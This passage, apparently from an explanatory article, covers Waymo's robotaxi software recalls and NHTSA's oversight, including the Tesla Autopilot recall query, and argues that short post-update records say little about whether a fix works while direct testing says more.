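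Waymo filed the autumn recall, 26E086, on 19 November. Waymo was still developing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. In the meantime, Waymo is keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

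The second recall filed that day followed a crash on 8 May. An officer directing traffic had signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it did. Then passing vehicles briefly hid the officer, and the robotaxi moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. When it filed the recall, the whole fleet had been running the new software for less than two weeks, far too short a time to judge the fix by its record on the road.

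### The gates and chains

Waymo's earlier recall over gates and chains looks more successful. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles running software released before 7 November 2024. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, the cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with such barriers between 2022 and 2024, with no injuries. Waymo finished updating the fleet in late December 2024 and filed the recall in May 2025.

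NHTSA had begun a wider inquiry in May 2024, prompted by 22 reports, 17 of them involving collisions, of robotaxis that crashed, behaved unexpectedly or may have broken traffic laws. Waymo said it had already identified gates and chains as a weakness and was working on updates when the inquiry started. Baron reports that the inquiry ended after the company updated its software.

An update gives reason to expect fewer crashes, but only the record of later encounters can show that there were fewer. The early record could not have shown much. Seven crashes in three years is about one every five months, and the recall filing came less than five months after the update was finished. If the fix was useless and crashes continued at the old average rate, there was still about a 40% chance of no crashes in that time. The fleet was growing, so the true chance was probably lower.

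More time has passed since then, and none of Waymo's later recalls described here concerns gates or chains, which is mild evidence that the fix held. A similar absence of recalls over school buses would be weaker evidence. Hitting a gate damages the car and records a jolt in its sensor data, but if a car passes a school bus without touching anyone, Waymo may not notice unless somebody is looking for it.

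The gate problem was also easier to specify than the school bus problem. A car should never drive into a closed gate, regardless of local traffic law or what other drivers are doing. Engineers can hang a chain across a test track and drive at it from many angles and in different light. At a school bus, the car has to recognise the signals, keep waiting even when other drivers go past, and sometimes correctly handle bad advice from a person.

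### Testing the remedy directly

NHTSA can test a fix itself as well as review incident reports. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings and checks meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, in April 2024, citing crashes involving cars that had received the update and preliminary results from its own tests of updated cars.

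Those tests matter because that remedy is hard to judge from crashes. Tesla's update was meant to change how people behave, and a driver can ignore a warning that works as designed. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part, so counting the cars that had received the software would overstate how many were using the whole fix. NHTSA could test an updated car to see how long it let a driver look away, without waiting for another crash.

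The agency could test Waymo's school-bus remedy in a similar way. It could park a bus with flashing lights on a closed road, send robotaxis towards it from each direction, and let other cars drive past while the robotaxis wait. In some runs, the remote assistant should answer "No".
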